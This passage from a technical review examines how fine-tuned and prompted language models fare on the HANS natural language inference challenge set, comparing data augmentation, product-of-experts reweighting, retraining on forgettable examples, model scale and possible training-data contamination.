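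The rule gives the wrong answer for entailed passives, such as the premise *The authors were supported by the tourists* with the hypothesis *The tourists supported the authors*. Accuracy on these fell from 100% to 67%, the largest drop on any entailment construction. After the augmentation, BERT labeled 33% of the entailed passives "non-entailment" but only 13% of the non-entailed ones, which is worse than guessing. A subsequence hypothesis keeps the premise's word order, so the rule would also explain why accuracy on most subsequence constructions improved so little.

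That rule can't explain all of the improvement, though, because accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on pairs like *The managers heard the secretary resigned* and *The managers heard the secretary*, where no noun moves from one side of a verb to the other. To apply the rule, BERT also has to track where each noun is relative to each verb, which takes more than detecting word overlap.

Combining inversion with passivization seems to reduce the loss of accuracy on entailment pairs. The combined set of 405 pairs includes entailed passives, which contradict the noun-order rule. With this set, accuracy was 92% on the lexical-overlap entailment pairs, compared with 77% for inversion alone, and 65% on HANS overall, compared with 63%. Inversion alone gave higher accuracy only on the non-entailment half of HANS.

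### How many examples are enough?

A model that drops one shortcut can pick up another. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) studies this in simplified settings, with a weak feature (the shortcut) and a strong one (the intended rule), and reports three limits on what counterexamples can do:

- They help less when the strong feature is harder for the model to extract.
- They often hurt before they help, and when they make up about 1% of the training data or less, models tend to move to a new weak feature instead of the strong one.
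- They have no effect when the strong feature almost never appears without the weak one in training.

All the inversion sets are smaller than 1% of MNLI, and the noun-order rule would be a new weak feature of this kind. However, the 1% figure shouldn't be taken as a threshold for MNLI, because the overlap shortcut applies to so few of the training pairs that 1,215 counterexamples are a large share of them.

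The inversion results also include a drop in accuracy. With the original MNLI premise, adding 101 inverted pairs lowered accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs from 28% to 7%, while adding 405 raised it to 40%. If the spread between seeds was the same as in the 100 ordinary runs, the drop is nearly four standard errors, so variation between seeds probably doesn't explain it. But the researchers drew each set of pairs only once, and an unlucky set of 101 could have caused the drop.

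Counterfactually augmented data is a broader form of augmentation, in which people edit existing examples just enough to change the label, without targeting a particular shortcut. According to *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), such edits can teach a model to ignore a shortcut, but only through the features that the editors happened to change. Existing datasets cover few kinds of edit, so the benefit levels off as they grow, and they can strengthen other spurious correlations. The paper also cites earlier work in which such data didn't improve NLI models on new test sets. Results on HANS show the same pattern on a small scale, since examples of one construction helped with closely related constructions but not much else.

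### Product of experts

Reweighting changes how much each MNLI pair contributes to training. It adds no pairs, so it can't teach a model the HANS templates. The usual approach starts with a bias model, which is deliberately weak and can use little besides the shortcut. The main model then learns mostly from the pairs that the bias model gets wrong.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained models in this way using what is now called a product of experts. The bias model assigns each label a probability b, the main model assigns it a probability m, and training uses their normalized product:

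p(label) = b(label) × m(label) / Σ b(k) × m(k)

The sum runs over all labels k. Training keeps the bias model fixed and adjusts the main model so that p is high for the correct label. Only the main model makes predictions at test time.

In ordinary training, a pair pushes the main model towards the right label in proportion to 1 − m(right label). With a product of experts, the push is proportional to 1 − p(right label). Suppose there are only two labels, and the bias model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.89 whenever the overlap is complete. A main model that knows nothing yet gives both labels 0.5. For an entailment pair:

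p(entailment) = (0.89 × 0.5) / (0.89 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.5) = 0.89

The push is then 0.11 instead of the ordinary 0.5, because the bias model's prediction for this pair is already nearly right. For a counterexample, p(non-entailment) is 0.11 and the push is 0.89, so each counterexample counts about eight times as much as each entailment pair. The table shows the total push from MNLI's 2,158 entailment pairs and from its 261 counterexamples, for a main model that gives all of them the same probability of entailment.

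| Main model's probability of entailment | Ordinary training: towards / away from the shortcut | Product of experts: towards / away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,079 / 131 | 233 / 233 |
| 0.9 | 216 / 235 | 29 / 258 |

Ordinary training initially pushes the model strongly towards the overlap shortcut. With a product of experts, the pushes towards and away from the shortcut cancel from the beginning, so learning it doesn't reduce the main model's loss. If the main model relies on overlap anyway, training pushes it strongly away from the shortcut.

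The method still needs counterexamples. If the shortcut gave the right label for every training pair and the bias model predicted that label with full confidence, p would be 1 for every pair and the main model would learn nothing. He and colleagues tested this by adding a word to each hypothesis that revealed the label in some of the training pairs. When it did so in 90% of them, ordinary models lost about 20 points on test pairs where the word was random, while the debiased models lost at most about 5. At 100%, all the models performed at chance.

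### What the bias model needs to know

He and colleagues tried three bias models with BERT-base. The first saw only the hypothesis, the second saw both sentences as unordered sets of words, and the third used handcrafted features such as word overlap, negation and length. They report HANS results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and aren't comparable with accuracy. Because the two halves of HANS are the same size, the accuracies e (entailment) and n (non-entailment) can be recovered from the two F1 scores:

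F1(entailment) = 2e / (e + 2 − n)  and  F1(non-entailment) = 2n / (n + 2 − e)

Solving these for each part of HANS gives the approximate accuracies below. The middle three columns are for non-entailment pairs.

| Bias model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 52% |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3% | 69% | 14% | 26% | 67% |
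| Unordered words | 82.1% | 66% | 18% | 26% | 65% |
| Handcrafted features | 81.7% | 62% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

(The comparison table in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* lists the handcrafted model's F1 scores as accuracies, which puts it at 66% overall instead of about 69%.)

The handcrafted features, which include word overlap, gave the best result overall. But the hypothesis-only model did best on the lexical-overlap pairs, which is odd because it isn't given the premise and so can't measure overlap. Down-weighting pairs that fit the overlap shortcut therefore can't explain BERT's rise from 4% to 69% on those pairs.

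Longer training is one possible reason for the gain. He and colleagues trained ordinary BERT for four epochs and the debiased versions for eight, because the debiased ones converged slowly. Longer fine-tuning alone helps BERT-base get more of these pairs right. They don't report results for an ordinary BERT trained for eight epochs, which would show how much of the gain comes from the product of experts.

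They applied the same method to ESIM. With the handcrafted bias model, its accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs works out at about 13% for non-entailment and 83% for entailment, a mean of 48%. It answered "non-entailment" more often but was no better at distinguishing non-entailment pairs from entailment pairs. BERT's mean on the same pairs was 75%. Both models had the same counterexamples with similar extra weight, but only BERT, which was pretrained, learned the distinction from them. ESIM reached 100% with 30,000 HANS-like pairs, so it can learn the distinction but seems to need far more examples than BERT.

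He et al. also tried a cruder method, deleting every pair the bias model got right and training on the rest. With the handcrafted bias model, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell to 52% and it answered "non-entailment" for most HANS pairs, presumably because high overlap had become a sign of non-entailment in the remaining data.

### Training again on forgotten pairs

A product of experts usually requires someone to know what the shortcut is. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to find counterexamples without that knowledge. Rajaee and colleagues later removed different groups of pairs from this method.

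One study trained a simple model on MNLI for five epochs and checked its predictions after each epoch to find "forgettable" pairs, meaning those the model never got right or got right and later got wrong. The study then fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI for three epochs, followed by three more epochs on only the forgettable pairs at a lower learning rate.

| Second round of training | Pairs | MNLI | HANS overall |
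|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Random pairs | 63,390 | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Forgotten by a model without word order | 63,390 | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| Forgotten by an LSTM | 46,740 | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Forgotten by BERT itself | 17,748 | 83.0% | 68.9% |

The second row controls for extra training; He and colleagues' experiment had no such control. Three more passes over random pairs added less than a point, so the 7.6-point gain comes from the choice of pairs.

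Not all the forgettable pairs are counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, but counterexamples are more common among them than in MNLI as a whole. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap as the fraction of the distinct words in a pair that appear in both sentences. In MNLI as a whole, this averages 0.33 for entailment pairs and 0.22 for the others. Among the pairs that the model without word order forgot, it averages 0.26 for entailment and 0.30 for the others, so the correlation is reversed. The correlation between negation and contradiction disappears. Words like *not* and *never* occur in 31.5% of all contradiction hypotheses in MNLI but in only 9.9% of the forgettable ones, about the same as for the other labels.

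The method therefore weakens several shortcuts at once. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* quotes a breakdown for the LSTM version, which had a somewhat higher overall score of 74%. Accuracy was 82% on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs, 41% on the subsequence ones and 61% on the constituent ones, compared with 73%, 23% and 18% for the largest inversion set. Giving existing MNLI pairs more weight thus improved BERT's accuracy on the subsequence and constituent pairs more than adding 1,215 new pairs of a single kind did.

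Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compare their result with published scores for other reweighting methods with BERT-base, which range from 64.0% to 69.2%. The ranking of the methods means little because their baselines differ. Ordinary BERT scored 62.9% in Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' experiments but about 52% in experiments by He and colleagues. The hypothesis-only product of experts gained about 15 points over its baseline, twice as much as the second round of training on forgettable pairs, though its final score was lower.

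### Reweighting BERT compared with reweighting RoBERTa

*UNMASK* reports results for the same reweighting methods on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, so the gains can be compared. The researchers used a language model to generate surface features that might act as shortcuts, such as an overlap of more than half the words or a negation in the hypothesis. They kept ten that were correlated with a label in MNLI, and their bias model used only features of this kind. The table gives accuracy in percent for three seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses. The first three columns of scores are for non-entailment pairs.

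| Model and training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 (9.8) | 1.4 (1.2) | 5.3 (0.9) | 52.4 (1.7) |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 (18.9) | 15.3 (2.7) | 29.0 (1.9) | 63.8 (4.1) |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 (5.5) | 30.2 (6.7) | 40.7 (4.4) | 74.5 (1.4) |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 (2.9) | 36.4 (5.1) | 52.0 (4.4) | 78.0 (1.1) |

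BERT gained 45 points on the lexical-overlap pairs and RoBERTa gained 8. With only three seeds and results that varied widely between them, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 84 points for BERT's gain and about −4 to 19 for RoBERTa's, so RoBERTa might not have improved on these pairs.

Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain why RoBERTa gained less than BERT. On the subsequence pairs, where RoBERTa had plenty of room, it gained 6 points and BERT gained 14. The product of experts also multiplied BERT's odds of a right answer on the lexical-overlap pairs by about 11, and RoBERTa's by less than 2. RoBERTa apparently learns most of what it can from the counterexamples without the product of experts.

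Reweighted BERT also did worse than ordinary RoBERTa on all three kinds of pair, by 26, 15 and 12 points. On the lexical-overlap pairs, the product of experts cut the gap between the two models from 71 points to 26 when applied only to BERT, and to 34 when applied to both. So perhaps half or more of RoBERTa's advantage on these pairs comes from learning more from the counterexamples, which BERT can also do when they are given extra weight. The rest seems to require RoBERTa's pretraining.

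Even this estimate is uncertain, because ordinary BERT did unusually badly in these experiments. It scored 9.5%, while the 100 ordinary runs averaged 28% and the best of them reached 55% without reweighting. Measured from 28%, BERT's gain from the product of experts would be about 26 points instead of 45. The reported settings suggest that BERT was trained for too few updates. With 1,024 examples per step, five epochs come to about 1,900 updates, compared with about 37,000 for three epochs at 32 examples per step. The learning rate was set to rise over the first 2,000 steps, so if each of those steps is one update, it never reached its peak. RoBERTa had a smaller batch and more than twice as many updates.

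Some of BERT's gain also came from predicting "non-entailment" more often. Judging by the overall scores, its accuracy on the entailment half fell from about 99% to 95% with the product of experts, and to about 85% with a method that gives extra weight to the training pairs that an ordinary model gets wrong. *UNMASK* instead reports that accuracy on the entailment pairs stayed above 97% for every method but one, which erased the shortcut features from the model's internal vectors. The reweighting method raised BERT's overall HANS score by 6 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.

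BERT and RoBERTa both still used overlap in ordinary sentences. The researchers had a language model edit MNLI pairs to remove a surface feature while keeping the label the same, then measured the change in the classifier's probabilities. Removing high overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" for both models. Of the seven other features, four did not affect RoBERTa, but three of those four did affect BERT. For BERT, reweighting with the product of experts reduced the average effect of removing a feature by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across the three seeds.

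## DeBERTa, T5 and later language models

After ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, RoBERTa-large still gets roughly 35% to 45% of the HANS non-entailment pairs wrong. Later models differ from it in ways that might reduce those errors. DeBERTa has a different architecture, the largest T5 is about thirty times the size of RoBERTa-large, and recent chat models can attempt NLI without any fine-tuning.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models on MNLI and, separately, on SNLI. They used two sizes each of RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, five sizes of T5, and ten models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, which generate text from left to right. They trained every model for three epochs with 32 examples per step, using whichever of six learning rates gave the lowest training loss after 1,000 steps. They report 51 trained models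 per task, which implies that they trained 16 of the models with three seeds each and the other three, presumably the largest, with one.

The table of HANS results lists only one model for each kind of pair, the one whose HANS accuracy compares best with its own in-distribution accuracy. It therefore doesn't show how HANS accuracy changes with size across the five T5 models, which would have been a good test of scale because they shared one setup. The table also combines the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS, so the last column below gives the lowest non-entailment accuracy consistent with each score.

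| Training data | HANS part | Model named | Parameters | In-distribution | HANS | Non-entailment, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical overlap | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | 89.66 | 98.48 | 97.0 |
| MNLI | Subsequence | OPT-125M | 125M | 74.39 | 56.09 | 12.2 |
| MNLI | Constituent | OPT-350M | 331M | 81.76 | 62.87 | 25.7 |
| SNLI | Lexical overlap | T5-11B | 11.3B | 92.13 | 98.95 | 97.9 |
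| SNLI | Subsequence | T5-3B | 2.8B | 92.16 | 70.26 | 40.5 |
| SNLI | Constituent | DeBERTa-v3-large | 435M | 92.24 | 71.17 | 42.3 |

OPT-125M is in the table because its accuracy on MNLI is low, so it has less room to drop. Its 56% on the subsequence pairs is probably not the best score of the 19 models.

### A limit on the unnamed models

The way Gupta and colleagues chose the winners also limits how well the other models can have done. If OPT-125M had the best difference on the subsequence pairs, −18.30 points, every other MNLI-trained model must satisfy

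HANS subsequence accuracy ≤ MNLI accuracy − 18.30

The same reasoning applies to the constituent pairs, with a difference of −18.89. T5-11B scored 91.46% on MNLI, so it got at most 73.2% on the subsequence pairs and 72.6% on the constituent pairs. DeBERTa-v3-base got at most 71.4% and 70.8%.

Averaged over the three parts of HANS, accuracy is at most 80.2% for DeBERTa-v3-base and, even if it got every lexical-overlap pair right, 81.9% for T5-11B. RoBERTa-large scored between 77.1% and 82.1% in the earlier comparisons. Those comparisons used different training code, so a difference of a few points means little, but T5-11B cannot have improved much on RoBERTa-large despite being about thirty times its size.

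A second table by Gupta and colleagues lists the best challenge-set scores among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy. It gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but that figure repeats the lexical-overlap score and can't be right. The best scores on the subsequence and constituent pairs are 70.3% and 71.2%, so the mean of the three is 80.1%.

In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, RoBERTa-base scored about 70% on the constituent pairs and 64% on the subsequence pairs. Later models have nearly solved the lexical-overlap pairs but do little better than RoBERTa-base on the other two types. MNLI also has few counterexamples to the subsequence and constituent heuristics, and more to the lexical-overlap heuristic. If this scarcity limits the scores, even a larger or better pretrained model needs more counterexamples with these constructions. But the subsequence and constituent pairs may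 simply be harder.

### DeBERTa and the passives

DeBERTa-v3-base scored 98.48% on the lexical-overlap part, which has 10,000 pairs, so it made about 152 errors. The part includes 1,000 non-entailed passives, and even if all 152 errors fell on these, the model got about 85% of them right. The 30 RoBERTa-base runs averaged 18% on the same construction, and the best reached 41%.

DeBERTa-v3-base has about half as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, so getting the passives right doesn't require a very large model. It may succeed because it handles a word's content and position separately.

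DeBERTa-v3 also has a different pretraining task. A small second network replaces some words with plausible guesses, and the main model classifies each word in the passage as original or replaced. Gupta and colleagues list DeBERTa-v3 under masked-word prediction, but that was the task for DeBERTa's first version. In the new task, the main model makes a prediction for every word instead of only the hidden ones, so it may learn more from the same text.

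The result for DeBERTa-v3-base combines the effects of both changes. One way to separate them would be to fine-tune RoBERTa-base and the base sizes of DeBERTa's first and third versions with the same code. The first version has the new attention but the old pretraining task. If it handled passives about as well as the third version, the pretraining task would matter little for passives.

Larger models fine-tuned for longer can also get most passives right. In experiments by Bandel and colleagues, RoBERTa-large got 92.4% of the 5,000 lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs right after six epochs, leaving about 380 errors. Even if all of these errors were on the 1,000 passives, the model would still have got about 62% of the passives right. RoBERTa-base got 76.8% of the same set right, leaving about 1,160 errors, so it could have got every passive wrong.

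### T5 and its supervised tasks

T5 treats every task as text generation, so for NLI it writes out the label. The original models were pretrained on labelled tasks as well as unlabelled text, which Gupta and colleagues record as "multitask" training. MNLI was very likely one of those tasks, because it belongs to GLUE, the standard collection of language-understanding tasks when T5 came out.

If T5's pretraining included MNLI, the model had already been trained on MNLI's counterexamples before the three epochs of fine-tuning began, and this extra training could explain a lead over RoBERTa. The SNLI-trained T5 models in the table would also have been trained on those counterexamples. T5 v1.1, a later release, leaves the supervised tasks out of pretraining, so fine-tuning both releases in the same way would help to measure this effect, although v1.1 also has some changes to the architecture.

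DeBERTa-v3-large provides clearer evidence because its pretraining includes no supervised NLI task. After fine-tuning on SNLI, it scored 71.2% on the constituent pairs, so a model can get a substantial share of these pairs right without fine-tuning on MNLI's counterexamples. But SNLI has counterexamples of its own, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone is enough.

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI dataset that crowdworkers and a language model produced together. The model scored 78.3% on WANLI's own test pairs, and they report that it did not "break" on any part of HANS. They don't define "break" for this test. If they allowed a drop of at most three points, as they did elsewhere in the paper, the model scored at least 75.3% on each part. That would be higher than the upper limits of 73.2% and 72.6% for the MNLI-trained T5-11B.

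The gain is at least two or three points but could be much larger. Both results use the same pretrained model, so the gain would have to come from the fine-tuning data or chance. T5-11B was probably one of the models with a single run, which makes chance harder to rule out.

The largest T5 model still does poorly on paraphrases. After training on Quora questions, T5-11B scored 50.8% on PAWS, compared with 39.5% for RoBERTa-large in experiments by Tu and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues also gave their Quora-trained models 53 simple tests on topics such as negation and word order. T5-3B and T5-11B did better than the smaller T5 models, but accuracy levelled off well below 100%, and on some tests a larger model scored at least ten points lower than a smaller one. LLaMA-2-13B, a newer model, did no better than T5-11B. These tests concern paraphrase, so they can only suggest how a full set of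 HANS scores would vary with model size.

### LLaMA and Qwen with 1,000 MNLI pairs

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 1,000 MNLI examples, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It did not use HANS to choose any settings.

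They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that also give the model a written rule. The rule tells the model not to rely on any of the three HANS heuristics, and to answer "entailment" only if the premise guarantees the hypothesis. The "prompt" method puts this rule before each training example. The third method, contrastive prior steering, uses each example alone, with the correct rule, and with a wrong rule that recommends the shortcuts. Its loss is

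L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − 0.1 × L₋)

Here L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the right answer in these three versions, and λ is 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Training makes the right answer more likely after the correct rule and less likely after the wrong one. At test time, the input contains neither rule.

| Model | Method | MNLI, two labels | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
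| | Prompt | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| | Contrastive | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| | Prompt | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| | Contrastive | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

The MNLI scores aren't comparable with the usual three-label ones, because a model can no longer lose points by confusing neutral with contradiction.

The ordinary runs are the most useful for separating the effect of pretraining from that of counterexamples. A random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs contains on average 0.7 complete-overlap counterexamples by McCoy and colleagues' count, or 1.9 by Tu and colleagues' count. About half of such samples would contain none by the smaller count. Yet LLaMA and Qwen got 39% and 45% of the HANS non-entailment pairs right, not far below the 48% that RoBERTa-base reached in one study after training on all of MNLI.

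BERT-base did far worse with a similar amount of data. In experiments by Rajaee and colleagues, it got 0.1% of the non-entailment pairs right after training on 512 ordinary MNLI examples. The method was different, since BERT filled in a blank between the sentences, but a gap of around 40 points is hard to attribute to that alone. The newer models' size, their much larger pretraining corpora, or labelled NLI data they had already seen could explain the rest of the gap.

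These runs differ from the deletion experiment because a random sample of 1,000 would still contain about 64 of the high-overlap non-entailment pairs that Tu and colleagues removed in their largest deletion. It would also contain only five or six entailment pairs with complete overlap, so it would provide little evidence for the shortcut. LLaMA's 39% therefore doesn't show how the model would do on a full training set without counterexamples.

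The contrastive method's gains, 8 points for LLaMA and 5 for Qwen, may come mainly from making the models more likely to answer "non-entailment" in general, rather than from better understanding of the sentences. LLaMA's ability to separate entailment from non-entailment pairs, as measured by d′, falls from about 2.8 to 2.2, and Qwen's stays at about 2.3. The estimate for LLaMA is rough because it depends heavily on a few errors where accuracy is near 100%, and d′ can mislead when a model gets some constructions nearly all right and others nearly all wrong.

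The results come from three seeds, but the table doesn't show how much they varied. Adding the rule to the prompt during training raised LLaMA's score by 3 points and lowered Qwen's by 2, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Even with a rule describing all three HANS heuristics, the best model got only half of the non-entailment pairs right.

### Models that answer from a prompt

Prompting uses an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, instead of fine-tuning, so the model's weights don't change. If a prompted model avoided the shortcut, MNLI fine-tuning could not be the reason.

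Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested GPT-4o without examples. They also tested whether it helped to add an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) of each sentence, a graph that records who does what to whom. The table includes their results, two ChatGPT-3.5 scores they quote from separate studies, and Gupta and colleagues' few-shot result for Mistral-7B.

| Model and input | MNLI | HANS overall | Non-entailment, at least |
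|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, few-shot | 47 | 50 | – |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 89 | 75 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, sentences only | 91 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, sentences and AMR | 75 | 87 | 74 |
| GPT-4o, AMR only | 68 | 70 | 40 |

Mistral scored between 50.01% and 50.04% on each of the three parts of HANS. Random guessing on 10,000 pairs has a standard error of half a point, so three scores this close to 50% almost certainly mean that it gave the same answer nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues note that, according to its release information, Mistral's instruction data did not include the standard collections of NLP training sets, which probably makes it the least contaminated model in the table. But it scored only 47% on MNLI, so it could hardly do NLI from the prompt, and its failure on HANS is weak evidence about what grammar it had learned.

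GPT-4o did much better. It scored 82% overall, so it must have got at least 64% of the non-entailment pairs right, and the figure is higher if it made any mistakes on the entailment half. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this score doesn't show the limits of current systems.

Adding the AMR raised GPT-4o's HANS accuracy by 5 points but lowered its MNLI accuracy by 16. Min and colleagues found that the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording and push the model towards "non-entailment". This helps on HANS, where the two sentences in each pair look alike and half the pairs are non-entailment, but hurts on ordinary sentences that express the same meaning in different words. A prompted model's HANS accuracy can therefore rise because it gives one answer more often, as BERT-base's did with longer fine-tuning.

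They also tested GPT-4o with five examples in the prompt, drawn at random from the training set of the dataset being tested. On HANS, overall accuracy stayed about the same even though the prompt contained HANS examples.

### Exposure to NLI data before the test

GPT-4o matched a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI without any examples in the prompt. MNLI's labels follow conventions that an instruction only partly conveys, such as when a doubtful case counts as neutral instead of contradiction. GPT-4o may have inferred these conventions from general knowledge of the task, or it may have been trained on MNLI. OpenAI has not published the list of training data that would settle this.

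A model can also learn that word overlap is not enough from other datasets, such as PAWS and Adversarial NLI, which contains pairs that people wrote to fool existing models. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) found in *Think Twice* that training question-answering models on an adversarial dataset of this kind was among the most effective ways to reduce their reliance on known shortcuts. A model trained on such data during instruction tuning could do well on HANS even if pretraining on unlabelled text had contributed little.

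This is hard to rule out for Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, because its training mixture has more than 1,800 tasks, according to Mikula and colleagues. Researchers would need to check that mixture for MNLI, PAWS, adversarial NLI and HANS itself before a HANS score for Flan-T5 could count as evidence about pretraining.

Training on a task's ordinary data doesn't guarantee robustness, however. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical examples with different answers. Although the model's instruction tuning had included the training data for all but one of the tasks, it got every example in a group right much less often than it answered the original examples correctly. Performance on HANS probably depends on whether a model saw pairs that contradict the shortcut, and how many.

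Developers can try to remove test data before pretraining. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, describe a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA and its pretraining corpus of about 339 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed downstream task data from the corpus by searching for shared runs of words. They also evaluated the model on HANS with examples in the prompt and no MNLI fine-tuning.

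The filter matters because the corpus includes GitHub code and web snapshots from December 2020 and January 2021, well after HANS was published. HANS sentences average only about nine words, so the filter could miss them if it searches for longer matches, and no search for exact matches would find a reworded example. But Smith and colleagues document the corpus and their attempt to clean it, which makes their model better suited to this question than one with unknown training data.

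The errors give some indirect evidence about exposure to HANS. Models trained on labelled HANS pairs quickly reach 100% on all three parts. DeBERTa-v3-base was nearly perfect on lexical overlap but got no more than about 71% on the other two, so it probably did not learn from HANS labels. LLaMA and Qwen, at 39% and 45% on the non-entailment pairs, also scored far below what thorough training on HANS produces. Occasional exposure during pretraining would have a smaller effect, and these scores can't rule it out.

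A better test would use a large model with a public pretraining corpus, so that researchers could search the corpus for NLI datasets. They could then fine-tune the model on MNLI with and without the high-overlap non-entailment pairs, as Tu and colleagues did with BERT and RoBERTa. If non-entailment accuracy stayed well above zero without those pairs, the remaining accuracy would come from pretraining. If it fell almost to zero, even a much larger model would still depend on the counterexamples.
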